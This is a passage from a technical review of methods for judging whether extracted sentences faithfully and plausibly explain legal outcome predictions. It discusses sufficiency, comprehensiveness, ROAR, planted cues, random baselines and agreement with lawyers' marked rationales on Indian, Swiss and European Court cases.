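This matters when a model favours one outcome by default. Suppose a model trained mostly on dismissals gives dismissal a probability of 0.80 on a full case and 0.76 on an empty page. An empty extract has a sufficiency of 0.04 under the original definition, which looks excellent, but its normalised sufficiency is 0. Normalising also makes the score unstable here, because it divides by 0.04, so a change of only 0.01 in p(extract) moves the score by 0.25. The text hardly affected this prediction, so there is little to explain, and it would be sensible to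 report such cases separately.

### The invented appeal again

In the invented appeal, the model gave acceptance a probability of 0.80, and occlusion picked S5 (the inquiry heard no evidence from the civil servant) and S6 (the court granted leave to appeal). The alternative explanation is S3 and S5, which both say the inquiry was unfair. Suppose the model gives acceptance a probability of 0.30 for an empty text.

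| | S5 and S6 | S3 and S5 |
|---|---|---|
| P(accept) on the pair alone | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| P(accept) without the pair | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency, original (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Sufficiency, reversed (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.90 |

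S3 and S5 explain the prediction better than S5 and S6 on every measure. Removing S3 and S5 also reverses the prediction, whereas the model still predicts acceptance without S5 and S6. Two extra runs per pair are enough to show that occlusion picked the worse pair by hiding one sentence at a time. But these runs only compare extracts already proposed, so they do not find the better pair in a judgment of 144 sentences.

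The two measures can disagree, for example when comparing S3 and S6 as single-sentence extracts. Hiding S3 lowers the probability to 0.77 and hiding S6 lowers it to 0.62, so comprehensiveness is 0.03 for S3 and 0.18 for S6. If the model gives 0.66 on S3 alone and 0.45 on S6 alone, sufficiency (in the original version) is 0.14 for S3 and 0.35 for S6. S6 is therefore the better extract by comprehensiveness, but S3 is better by sufficiency.

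Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice between them needs a justification. That choice depends partly on what the explanation is used to claim about the model. Sufficiency is the relevant test if a court tells an appellant that certain sentences were enough for the prediction, and comprehensiveness is the relevant test if the court says that the prediction depended on them.

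### What the two measures miss

Longer extracts tend to score better on both measures. Carton and colleagues point out that an extract consisting of the entire text gets a perfect score. For methods that rank tokens, DeYoung and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. For an average ILDC judgment, these extracts range from about 32 tokens (one or two sentences) to about 1,600.

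Carton and colleagues detect padding by removing random parts of an extract and measuring how fast the scores get worse. Dropping a padding sentence such as S1, which says when the civil servant joined the service, should change almost nothing. Dropping S5 from the pair S3 and S5 worsens sufficiency only from 0.06 to 0.14, but comprehensiveness falls from 0.45 to 0.03, because S5 returns to the remaining text and gives the same reason as S3. A slow change in sufficiency with a fast fall in comprehensiveness is a sign of repeated reasons.

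The scores also depend heavily on the model. Carton and colleagues tested rationales that people had marked in six datasets. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, was the most accurate model overall, but in five of the datasets its sufficiency scores were worse than those of at least one much simpler model. The scores sometimes kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off. Sufficiency scores are therefore a poor way to judge whether an Indian classifier's extracts are better than a Swiss one's. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) adds that sufficiency is useful for ranking methods, but that it is unclear what counts as a high or low score in absolute terms.

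Methods such as MaRC and ISR select text using nearly the same quantities as the measure, which gives them an advantage. Their high scores are therefore weaker evidence than those of a method that never used the measure.

The most serious problem is that the model has to read unfamiliar text with gaps, as it also does in occlusion. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that this makes it possible to raise the scores greatly without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary texts.

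### Removing text and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deal with the unfamiliar input by training a new model on data with the same kind of gaps. Their test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. The scoring method under test ranks the parts of every training and test example by importance to the original model.
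2. The program replaces the top 10% with a neutral value in both the training and test sets.
3. A new model with the same design trains from scratch on the altered training set, and the researchers measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. They repeat this for larger shares, and again with parts removed at random.

Removing the parts of the input that a good scoring method ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than removing parts at random. Hooker and colleagues showed on a large collection of photographs how much retraining affects this test. The original model's accuracy was 76.7%. It fell to 0.5% when they removed 90% of the pixels at random, but a model retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the original model, not from lost information. With retraining, several popular methods, including integrated gradients,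 were no better than random removal and often worse, although they had seemed to work without it.

ROAR measures how much information about the correct label remains in the data, not directly what the original classifier used. Suppose a classifier relies on sentences granting leave to appeal, and a faithful explanation method removes them from every case. A new classifier trained on what remains may learn to use sentences about unfair hearings and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a poor score to a method that correctly described the original classifier. So a small fall in accuracy is inconclusive, although a large one is good evidence for the method.

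Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and tried to solve this problem of repeated evidence. Their recursive version removes 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, uses the new model to score the importance of the remaining tokens, and then removes the next 10%. If the new model has switched to another statement of the same reason, a faithful method should find that statement in the next round.

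They tested four scoring methods on eight datasets, two of which consist of repetitive medical texts averaging about 2,200 tokens. On one of these two, simple gradients looked faithful only in the recursive version. Integrated gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as simple gradients and were rarely worth it. No method was consistently the best, and the ranking changed with the model and the task, so a court could not safely choose a method based on good results on film reviews.

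Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Testing four methods at nine levels of removal, with five training runs each, requires training 180 classifiers. The shape of the removed part can also affect the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the area of bird photographs at random. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle, though neither choice used any information about the model. Blurring the importance scores cannot add information about the model either, yet it improved the result in 150 of 162 comparisons. If text behaves similarly, a method that removes whole sentences will look better than random removal of single words for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The random control should therefore remove whole sentences too.

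The opposite test retrains the classifier on the extracts alone. Hooker and colleagues found that it barely distinguished good methods from bad ones. It has a further weakness with judgments, because the new classifier could learn to infer the outcome from which passages were chosen, rather than from what they say, and score well even when the extracts are worthless as explanations.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the need for a new model by training the original classifier on partly masked text from the start. Because the classifier is trained on text with gaps, researchers can remove text and test the same classifier that is in use. The paper argues that occlusion scores are valid only for models trained this way. This seems the most practical solution for a court, but the developer has to plan for it before training.

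### Planting a cue

A different approach is to create cases in which the researchers know what the model relied on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with film reviews and Wikipedia comments:

1. They invented marker words that occurred nowhere in the data.
2. They inserted the markers into copies of existing texts and let the markers decide the label, whatever the rest of the text said. These copies made the dataset 20% larger.
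3. They trained one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original one.
4. They tested both models on new texts with markers. The first had to be almost always right, which shows that it had learned the cue. The second had to do no better than chance, which shows that nothing else in those texts gave the label away.
5. They checked whether each scoring method ranked the markers above all other words.

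In the simplest version, a single marker decided the label. In the other two, either a marker counted only if a second one was present, or the order of two markers decided the label. The models passed both checks: those trained on the cue reached at least 99.7% accuracy, and the others reached 50%. The table shows the share of marker words that each method ranked at the top for BERT, across three datasets and the three kinds of cue.

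| Scoring method | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, best settings | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Both gradient methods start with the same gradients, one for each of the hundreds of entries in a token's vector. One method averages them, which lets positive and negative values cancel. The other takes their overall size, which prevents the cancelling. The choice between them made the difference between nearly perfect and poor results. For an older type of network, the overall size of the gradient found only about half the markers in most of the two-marker tests. So a report that names only "gradients" or "LIME" as its method leaves out an essential detail.

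The same test would suit court judgments. A researcher could add a made-up registry code to copies of real cases, make the code determine the label, and check whether the sentence containing it comes first in the extract. Placing the code in different chunks would also show whether the mismatch between the encoder's output and the final prediction harms the two-pass algorithms. To test for repeated reasons, the researcher could place the code in two sentences of the same case. Occluding one sentence at a time should fail this test.

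Madsen and colleagues consider planted cues the most valid of the earlier approaches they review, but note that a model may behave quite differently on texts without the cue. A registry code is also much easier to find than a legal reason spread over several paragraphs. Failing the test is strong evidence against a method, but a method that passes has only been shown to find a simple, decisive cue.

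Lawyers can create a more realistic version by editing a decisive fact, as they did for *JPO*. If changing the quantity of drugs changes the predicted penalty, the passage stating the quantity should appear in the extract. Editing a fact takes legal knowledge, but much less work than marking the reasons in a whole judgment.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this on image classifiers by replacing the model's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the importance scores before and after. A related test trains a model on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods, such as guided backpropagation, gave results that did not depend on the model's weights or its training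 data, even though they did well on other measures.

One could extract sentences from a judgment with the trained classifier and with a randomised one, and count how many the two extracts share. If each extract contains 40% of the sentences, as in the original ILDC algorithm, two unrelated extracts will share about 40% of their sentences by chance. A much larger overlap would suggest that the method responds to something in the text itself. Adding up word scores could cause this because it favours long sentences.

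Passing a sanity check is weak evidence for an explanation method, since a method that chose sentences at random would pass too. Failing is not always decisive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data, and that guided backpropagation passed on a task designed to remove confounding factors.

### Comparing with simple selections of equal length

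The easiest test is to compare an extract with random sentences from the case, its first sentences and its last sentences, keeping the total number of words the same. None of these selections uses the model, so a method that does no better than they do gives the reader no information about the model.

DeYoung and colleagues included random rankings in their benchmark. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and random ranking 0.058, so LIME was better than chance at finding text that affected the prediction. On reports of clinical trials, attention weights did no better than random ranking, with −0.002 against −0.001. A single random selection may score well by luck, so researchers should draw many and report what share of them the extract beat.

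For Indian judgments, the last sentences are a hard baseline to beat because they predict the outcome fairly well on their own. Any method that favours the end of the text will therefore look good. In the invented appeal, occlusion picked S5 and S6, the last two sentences, so a rule that always takes the last two would have produced the same extract without running the model.

### Fairness training and faithfulness in European Court cases

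*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used sufficiency and comprehensiveness to test whether training a legal classifier to be fairer changes how faithful its explanations are. The study used 11,000 European Court cases and trained LegalBERT, a BERT model pretrained on legal text, to predict which of ten articles the applicant had invoked. The model read only the first and last 256 tokens of each case, although about 80% of the cases are longer than 512 tokens.

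The fairness training builds on the stereotype content model (the SCM of the title), a psychological theory that stereotypes vary along two dimensions, warmth and competence. An extra loss pushes apart the model's vectors for words with opposite meanings on either dimension. As controls, El Kacemi and colleagues either paired the same words at random or used pairs such as "man" and "woman". They trained every version five times with different random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training.

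They used SHAP to explain the predictions for 200 test cases. Like LIME, SHAP runs the model on many partly masked copies of a text. It then divides the change in the output among the tokens. They measured sufficiency by the absolute change in probability, so a lower score is better, and an extract that raises the model's confidence also scores worse.

| Measure (average of five runs ± spread) | Ordinary training | With the fairness loss |
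|---|---|---|
| F1 (higher is better) | 0.670 ± 0.013 | 0.656 ± 0.012 |
| Gap between gender groups (lower is better) | 0.149 ± 0.010 | 0.156 ± 0.006 |
| Gap between ethnic groups (lower is better) | 0.119 ± 0.011 | 0.117 ± 0.003 |
| Sufficiency, top 1% of tokens (lower is better) | 0.129 ± 0.011 | 0.160 ± 0.017 |
| Sufficiency, top 5% | 0.128 ± 0.011 | 0.170 ± 0.016 |
| Sufficiency, top 10% | 0.128 ± 0.011 | 0.180 ± 0.018 |

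The gaps are the differences in the rate of positive predictions between cases with certain keywords about gender or ethnicity and cases without them. The gender figures are unreliable, since only 69 of the 1,000 test cases had no gender keywords.

The fairness loss did not make the model measurably fairer, but it made sufficiency worse in all five runs and at all three lengths. Integrated gradients showed a change in the same direction, while comprehensiveness hardly changed. Randomly paired words had a similar effect, raising sufficiency at 5% from 0.123 to 0.162, so the cause is this type of extra loss rather than anything specific to stereotypes. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot use explanation scores as a substitute for measuring fairness. Their results support this, but can't show what happens to explanations when a model becomes fairer, because their model did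 not.

The sufficiency scores are strange. With ordinary training, keeping about 51 tokens preserved the prediction no better than keeping 5. With the fairness loss, keeping more of the supposedly important text made the score worse. Perhaps the model was reacting mainly to the masks that replaced at least 90% of its input. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have distorted the results. Scores for random tokens and for a fully masked text would help show how much of the difference, if any, comes from the explanations.

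### A checklist for reporting

A report on extracts that explain predicted judgments should state:

- whether the extract explains the predicted or the recorded outcome, and how accurate the model is on the same cases
- whether the extract is supposed to be enough for the prediction, necessary for it, or both
- which parts of the case the model read, and whether information from unselected passages could reach the predictor
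- how long the extract is, in words and as a share of the text, and how the designers chose that length
- the exact scoring method, including how it combines token scores into sentence scores
- the formula for each measure, the direction in which it is good, the treatment of negative values, and the model's output on an empty text
- how the program hid text, and whether the model had trained on text with such gaps
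- whether the method optimised the measure on which it was tested
- the scores of random, first and last sentences with the same total length
- the result of a planted-cue test on texts as long as real judgments, with the type of cue
- the number of training runs and the spread between them (in the study by El Kacemi and colleagues, one run suggested that the fairness loss improved F1, but the average of five pointed the other way)

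## How extracted sentences compare with those lawyers choose

The tests so far compare an extract only with the model whose prediction it explains. When lawyers have marked sentences in the same case, researchers can also compare the extract with those sentences. This tests plausibility only indirectly, since a lawyer may find a passage convincing without having marked it. The result also depends on which lawyer marked the case.

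### Five experts and 56 Indian cases

Malik and colleagues had five legal experts separately rank sentences in the same 56 cases. The experts gave rank 1 to sentences leading immediately to the decision, rank 2 to others that contributed to it, rank 3 to signs that the Supreme Court disagreed with the lower court, and rank 4 or lower to background facts.

The experts seem to have ranked a large part of the average judgment, based on word counts that Prasad and colleagues later published, although Malik and colleagues write that the experts ranked only a small set of sentences in each case. The average case has 3,716 words, of which an expert put an average of 306 in rank 1, 406 in rank 2, 456 in rank 3 and 418 in the lower ranks. These total 1,586 words, or 43% of the judgment, so a program can match a good part of the selection by chance.

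The experts mostly agreed about outcomes. Any two of them made the same prediction in 86% to 95% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82. They differed more on how much an explanation should contain. Experts 1, 3 and 4 usually covered both the applicable law and procedural matters such as the lower court's jurisdiction, and disagreed among themselves mainly about whether to include facts. Experts 2 and 5 often marked only the minimum that led to the decision.

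Overlap-Min, one of the agreement scores, divides the text that two selections share by the size of the smaller selection. Its highest value was 0.91, between Experts 2 and 4, so nearly all of the smaller selection, presumably Expert 2's, was also in the larger one.

Some of the passages the experts marked are reasons for wrong predictions. In an inheritance case from 1961, the court held that an illegitimate son was entitled to a second share of his father's estate. Expert 4 assumed that the appellant was claiming this right and predicted that the appeal would succeed, but the appellant was contesting it and lost. In a case from 1962, two experts mistook an application to review an earlier judgment for an appeal, so when the court confirmed that judgment they predicted acceptance instead of rejection. The experts' accuracy figures imply that 17 of the 280 gold rationales support an outcome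 the court did not reach.

### The original algorithm's scores

Malik and colleagues compared their algorithm's extracts with the experts' selections using measures that mostly come from research on translation and summarisation:

- ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps.
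- Jaccard similarity divides what the two texts share by everything that appears in either.
- Overlap-Max works like Overlap-Min but divides by the size of the larger text.
- BLEU measures how many of the extract's words and word pairs also appear in the expert's text, and lowers the score if the extract is shorter.

Such measures are common in this field. *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset for predicting which Indian statutes apply to a case, uses ROUGE-L to compare two experts' explanations. But none of these measures corrects for chance, and since they compare words, two sentences about different points can score above zero because both contain "the appellant" and "the High Court".

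| Original algorithm compared with | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Overlap-Min | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Overlap-Max | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| BLEU | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Malik and colleagues read the Overlap-Min scores as high agreement with all the experts, but conclude from the other measures that the algorithm's explanations differ widely from a lawyer's. The high Overlap-Min scores are weak evidence of agreement, because if an expert marks 60% of a judgment, about 60% of a random extract will match by chance. The scores are highest for the three experts who marked the most text.

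BLEU shows the reverse pattern, probably also because of length. Its penalty for a short text is

exp(1 − r/c)

where c is the length of the extract and r the length of the expert's selection. The two overlap scores for Expert 4 suggest that the extract was about 0.42 times as long as the selection (0.35/0.83), which gives a penalty factor of 0.25. For Expert 2 the ratio is about 0.70 and the factor 0.65. This difference alone would make the BLEU score for Expert 2 about 2.6 times as high as the one for Expert 4, and the actual ratio is 3.

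### ORSE's reported gain of 50%

Prasad and colleagues report that ORSE improves on the original algorithm by an average of 50%. This figure is correct for their five measures only when ORSE keeps 40% of the sentences. The table gives the improvement in each score, averaged over the five experts.

| Measure | ORSE keeps 20% | ORSE keeps 30% | ORSE keeps 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 7% | 19% | 27% |
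| ROUGE-2 | 12% | 31% | 44% |
| ROUGE-L | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| Jaccard | 5% | 21% | 32% |
| BLEU | 10% | 70% | 114% |
| Average | 9% | 33% | 50% |

BLEU accounts for much of the 50%, and without it the average is about 34%. BLEU is also the measure that penalises short extracts. As the extract grew from 20% to 40% of the sentences, ORSE's BLEU score rose from 0.08 to 0.32 against Expert 4, who marked a lot, but only from 0.33 to 0.39 against Expert 2.

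The other four measures also depend on length. Suppose an expert marks a share q of the sentences and a program picks a share p at random. On average they have pq in common, so the expected Jaccard score is about

pq / (p + q − pq)

With q = 0.43, a program that ignored the content of the judgment would get the scores in the second column below. The third column gives the best possible scores, which a program would get if it picked only sentences the expert marked.

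| Share of sentences kept | Random selection | Best possible selection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.26 | 0.93 |

Selecting 40% of sentences instead of 20% raises the random score by 65% without any improvement in the choice of sentences. ORSE's Jaccard score rose from 0.34 to 0.43. These increases aren't directly comparable, because the published scores are based on words and the calculation counts whole sentences. The calculation therefore shows only the direction of the effect. The 43% used in the calculation is also approximate. Malik and colleagues give the average length of the same 56 cases as 2,894 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with 3,716 words.

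The original algorithm's extracts are barely longer than those Ob-HEx makes from the top 15% of sentences, so at 40% ORSE probably had more than twice as much text to match with the experts' choices. The comparison at 20%, where the average gain is 8.5%, is therefore the fairest of the three. Even there, ORSE explained a different and more accurate classifier, so some of the gain may come from the classifier rather than from how ORSE scores sentences.

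Prasad and colleagues also ran ORSE on a classifier built around GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, instead of a much smaller encoder trained on Indian law. At 40%, the average ROUGE-1 score was 0.575 with GPT-J and 0.571 with the small encoder. Both classifiers may have relied on the same passages, or extracts of this length may score about the same whichever classifier they explain.

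### Extracts of similar length

Prasad and colleagues designed a better comparison for Ob-HEx. Both algorithms explained the same classifier, by Malik and colleagues. Two of the three comparisons capped the length of the extracts and used only the experts' more important sentences, either ranks 1 to 3 (about 1,170 words) or rank 1 alone (about 306 words).

| Extracts | Compared with | ROUGE-1, original | ROUGE-1, Ob-HEx | Jaccard, original | Jaccard, Ob-HEx |
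|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full extracts, Ob-HEx keeping 15% of sentences | Ranks 1–3 | 0.447 | 0.470 | 0.312 | 0.331 |
| Top 512 words | Ranks 1–3 | 0.400 | 0.406 | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Top 256 words | Rank 1 | 0.298 | 0.329 | 0.188 | 0.216 |

The gains are small, but extra length cannot explain them, since the original algorithm's extracts were longer in all three comparisons. With the 512-word cap they were 21% longer, because Ob-HEx drew its shorter extracts from the top 10% of sentences, which often came to fewer than 512 words. The gain in that comparison was uneven, with the original algorithm doing better against Experts 3 and 4 on both measures. Ob-HEx did best at the shortest length, where it had to find the sentences that led directly to the decision. This is the most useful result for a lawyer, who is more likely to read 256 words than 1,500.

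Prasad and colleagues also applied Ob-HEx to a second classifier, built on LEGAL-BERT, which predicts outcomes more accurately. Its full extracts matched the experts' choices less well, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.436, slightly below the original algorithm's 0.447. The first classifier's encoder was trained only on the last 512 tokens of each case, where the court usually gives its reasons, while the second was trained on entire judgments. The first classifier's extracts may therefore be closer to the experts' choices mainly because it learned from the part of the text where lawyers find most of their reasons.

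Malik and colleagues found that occlusion gave the highest scores to chunks near the end, so a rule that always chose the last paragraphs might do nearly as well as ORSE or Ob-HEx. Neither algorithm was compared with last sentences or random sentences of equal length, which could have tested this.

### Paragraphs that the court cited

Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared their model's explanations with the European Court's own citations instead of lawyers' markings. The model chooses among three possible outcomes for each article. They scored every paragraph of fact with integrated gradients and with contrastive explanations, then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the scores matched the court's citations. The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

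| Actual outcome for the article | Integrated gradients | Contrastive explanations | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not invoked | −0.036 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Invoked, no breach | 0.018 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| Breach | −0.003 | 0.088 | −0.016 |

A second correlation measure gave similar results. The first row is weak evidence about legal reasoning, because there is no reason to expect paragraphs cited for one article to explain why the applicant did not invoke another. The second row is also weak evidence, since the model rarely identified an unsuccessful claim. But the model predicted breaches fairly well, with an F1 of 78, and the correlation for breaches was still at most 0.088. LEGAL-BERT, the main model, processes only a short stretch of text and so must have missed many of the cited paragraphs, but the results were much the same with Longformer, which can process longer documents.

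The court's citations are a noisy reference, but the methods can also give high ranks to paragraphs that favour the opposite outcome, as in one case about a father's access to his child. The model correctly predicted that the father would lose his claim of an unfair trial. The contrastive method gave its highest score to a paragraph in which a court dismissed his request because he had not submitted the required documents. This paragraph supports the outcome, and the European Court had cited it too. The method's second-ranked paragraph described how the person in charge of the child had refused to cooperate with supervised meetings, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues consider a reason to accept the claim. The top paragraph for integrated gradients was about an order granting the father four hours a week with the child, and the researchers also read it as favouring him.

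All three paragraphs are relevant to the dispute, and a lawyer might reasonably mark any of them as important. Each match would raise an overlap score, even though two of the paragraphs point away from the outcome they are supposed to explain.

The study's last experiment used concept erasure instead of extracts. This method alters a model's internal vectors so that a simple classifier can no longer detect a given concept in them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues took 27 types of legal argument or legal factor that experts had labelled in European Court cases, erased them one at a time, and tested whether the model still predicted outcomes as well. They found no statistically significant change and concluded that the model did not need these concepts.

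That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The largest fall in F1 was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and if a fall that large is not significant, the test is probably too small to detect most real effects. For many concepts, the simple classifier failed to find the concept even before the erasure, so there was little to erase. That failure is still a bad sign for the model, but it makes the unchanged predictions less informative.

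### Hiding what lawyers marked

Santosh and colleagues hid sentences that lawyers had labelled and measured how the model's confidence changed, rather than checking whether lawyers had also chosen the sentences most important to the model. The Swiss experts had labelled neutral passages as well as those that support or oppose the court's judgment. A passage could be part of a sentence, because one half of a sentence may contradict the other.

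If a model gave the facts the same weight as the experts did, removing passages that support the correct outcome would lower its confidence in a correct prediction, and removing passages that oppose that outcome would raise it. Removing a neutral passage would change little. When the model predicts the wrong outcome, the first two effects should be reversed.

The test uses 74 cases, 27 in German, 24 in French and 23 in Italian. The program made about 28,000 altered texts by removing one to four sentences with the same label from a case and closing the gap so that the text still looked natural. Removing several sentences together may reveal a reason that appears twice in the facts section. The test is less extensive than the number of texts makes it look, because each case supplied almost 400 of them on average, and those share most of their wording.

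The experts have already chosen the passages, so no method can gain an advantage by extracting more text. The test also treats supporting and opposing facts differently, which overlap scores cannot do.

Santosh and colleagues compared monolingual and multilingual models, including some trained on extra data or in other languages. This additional training had improved predictions in earlier work, but the models that predicted better did not necessarily respond to the marked passages more as the experts would. The Indian results with LEGAL-BERT are consistent with this. A court therefore can't assume that switching to a more accurate model will also improve the explanations.

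### Asking a lawyer to judge the extracts

Measuring overlap means treating the marked passages as the right answer. Namazov and colleagues instead asked a legal expert whether the extracts justified the outcome. They chose ten cases in which the European Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial (Article 6) and five about private and family life (Article 8).

Each case had three extracts, one each from MaRC, ISR and a lawyer, Expert A. Expert A read the facts without the court's reasoning, but knew which article was at issue and that the court had found a violation. A second lawyer, Expert B, then saw only the extracts and judged whether the passages in each one together *supported* a violation and whether they were *sufficient* to conclude that one had occurred. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines for these judgments using twelve pilot decisions.

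Nine of ISR's ten extracts and seven of MaRC's failed on both questions. MaRC's extracts usually failed to persuade a lawyer even though they best preserved the classifier's confidence, with the best normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness of all the methods tested.

Expert B complained mainly that the extracts were incomprehensible. Some fragments had no verb, such as "non-enforcement (section 74)", and others had no subject, such as "stated that, based". One was just "000.8. on 28". In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, about a long dispute over a flat, ISR selected a passage saying that the constitutional court had reached a conclusion about the applicant's right to a hearing within a reasonable time, but the extract stopped just before the conclusion itself.

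Expert A usually selected whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the order of events clear. That order matters particularly in fair-trial cases, where the violation may lie in the sequence and timing of the proceedings. Across the ten cases, Expert A marked 91 passages with 3,959 tokens, while MaRC selected 168 passages with 5,183 tokens, so a lack of text does not explain MaRC's failure.

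In an earlier round of the study, experts judged each fragment from five cases separately. They found that 13 of MaRC's 159 fragments and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. Agreement between the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. Namazov and colleagues dropped this question from the main study because a single fragment contained so little information.

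Ten cases are too few to estimate failure rates precisely. If nine of ten extracts fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, and for seven of ten the range is about 35% to 93%. So ISR's extracts very probably fail more often than not, but the study cannot show that MaRC's are better. One person made all the final judgments. Expert B could also have guessed which extracts came from a machine, because these were in lower case with stray spaces and symbols. Namazov and colleagues explain that more cases would have been too expensive, as the expert study had already cost thousands of euros.

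A more serious gap is that the paper does not report how many of Expert A's ten extracts passed, only that they were far more sufficient than the programs'. If Expert B had rejected, say, four of them, part of the programs' failure rate would reflect a strict standard or the difficulty of judging a case from excerpts. Classifier errors could also have contributed, because MaRC looks for text that supports the predicted outcome. If the classifier wrongly predicted "no violation" in one of these cases, a good extract would have failed Expert B's test.

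### Further checks on the European Court extracts

The faithfulness results also became less clear when Namazov and colleagues used ROAR, the test that retrains the classifier after each removal. They removed the same share of text for every method, so a method could not score better by selecting more. Accuracy fell most when they removed the tokens with the highest attention weights. Removing the text selected by MaRC or ISR also reduced accuracy substantially, but ISR now did better than MaRC. MaRC's lead therefore depends on the measure, and its extracts may have been unfaithful as well as implausible.

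Expert time is expensive, so Namazov and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace Expert B. They had Llama 3.1 (70B), Mixtral 8×7B and Gemma 2 (27B) judge the same 30 extracts. The table gives the models' agreement with Expert B as Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level), with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model, without examples | Is the extract sufficient? | Does it support a violation? |
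|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.60) |
| Mixtral | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.29) |
| Gemma | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | −0.23 (−0.55 to 0.10) |

Only one of the six intervals excludes zero. Showing the models Expert B's judgments of four other cases raised Gemma's scores but lowered Llama's. In one setting with such examples, Mixtral and Gemma agreed with each other about sufficiency at a kappa of 0.87, but neither model's kappa with Expert B was above 0.21. Agreement between language models therefore can't replace checking their judgments against a lawyer's.

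Even when a model's verdict was correct, its reason could be bad. Expert B rejected ISR's extract from *Malayevy v. Russia*, the eviction case, as random words that made no sense. Gemma also rejected it, but its stated reason was that a property dispute and an eviction do not interfere with private or family life. That reason is inadequate because Article 8 also protects the home. All three models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so these results are weak evidence of how well a language model would do the job today.

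### Why lawyers disagree with one another

Two experts marked the 40 European Court cases in RAVE, a dataset by Xu and colleagues, but agreed only weakly. The researchers found that the main cause was missing legal context. Article 6, for example, covers both biased courts and excessive delay. An expert who knows only that the applicant invoked Article 6 has to guess which complaint to look for, and two competent experts may guess differently. The models Xu and colleagues tested also agreed with the experts only to a limited extent.

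The Swiss experts agreed much more. In their first round on the German cases, before they discussed their differences, the Jaccard similarity between pairs of experts ranged from 0.64 to 0.82. These scores include the name of the lower court, which the experts also had to mark and could hardly disagree about. The experts were less consistent about passages that oppose the judgment than about those that support it. Santosh and colleagues had let them read the entire decision, including the court's reasoning, because the same fact can count for either side depending on how the court interpreted it.

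The contrast suggests that some disagreement comes from the instructions rather than the law. Lawyers who know which argument succeeded can look for the facts behind it, while lawyers who see only the facts must first decide what the case is about. A model that reads only the facts is in the same position as the second group. Comparing it with experts who have read the reasoning partly tests whether it predicted the court's argument.

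Experts differ in how much they mark even when they read the same text. Some of the Indian experts marked the bare minimum, while others marked a full account. Prasad and colleagues therefore argue that no single expert's explanation can serve as the truth, and they report results for all five. This is sensible, but an average over five experts does not show how close a program could reasonably get. The natural comparison is with the overlap between one expert and another, measured on extracts of the same length. If two lawyers reach a Jaccard score of only 0.45, a program that reaches 0.33 is much closer to them than it first appears.

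### A bad model, a bad extractor or another good reason

A low overlap score can mean that the model used the wrong reasons, that the extraction method misidentified the reasons the model used, or that the extract contains a valid reason the expert did not mark, and the score alone cannot show which of these happened.

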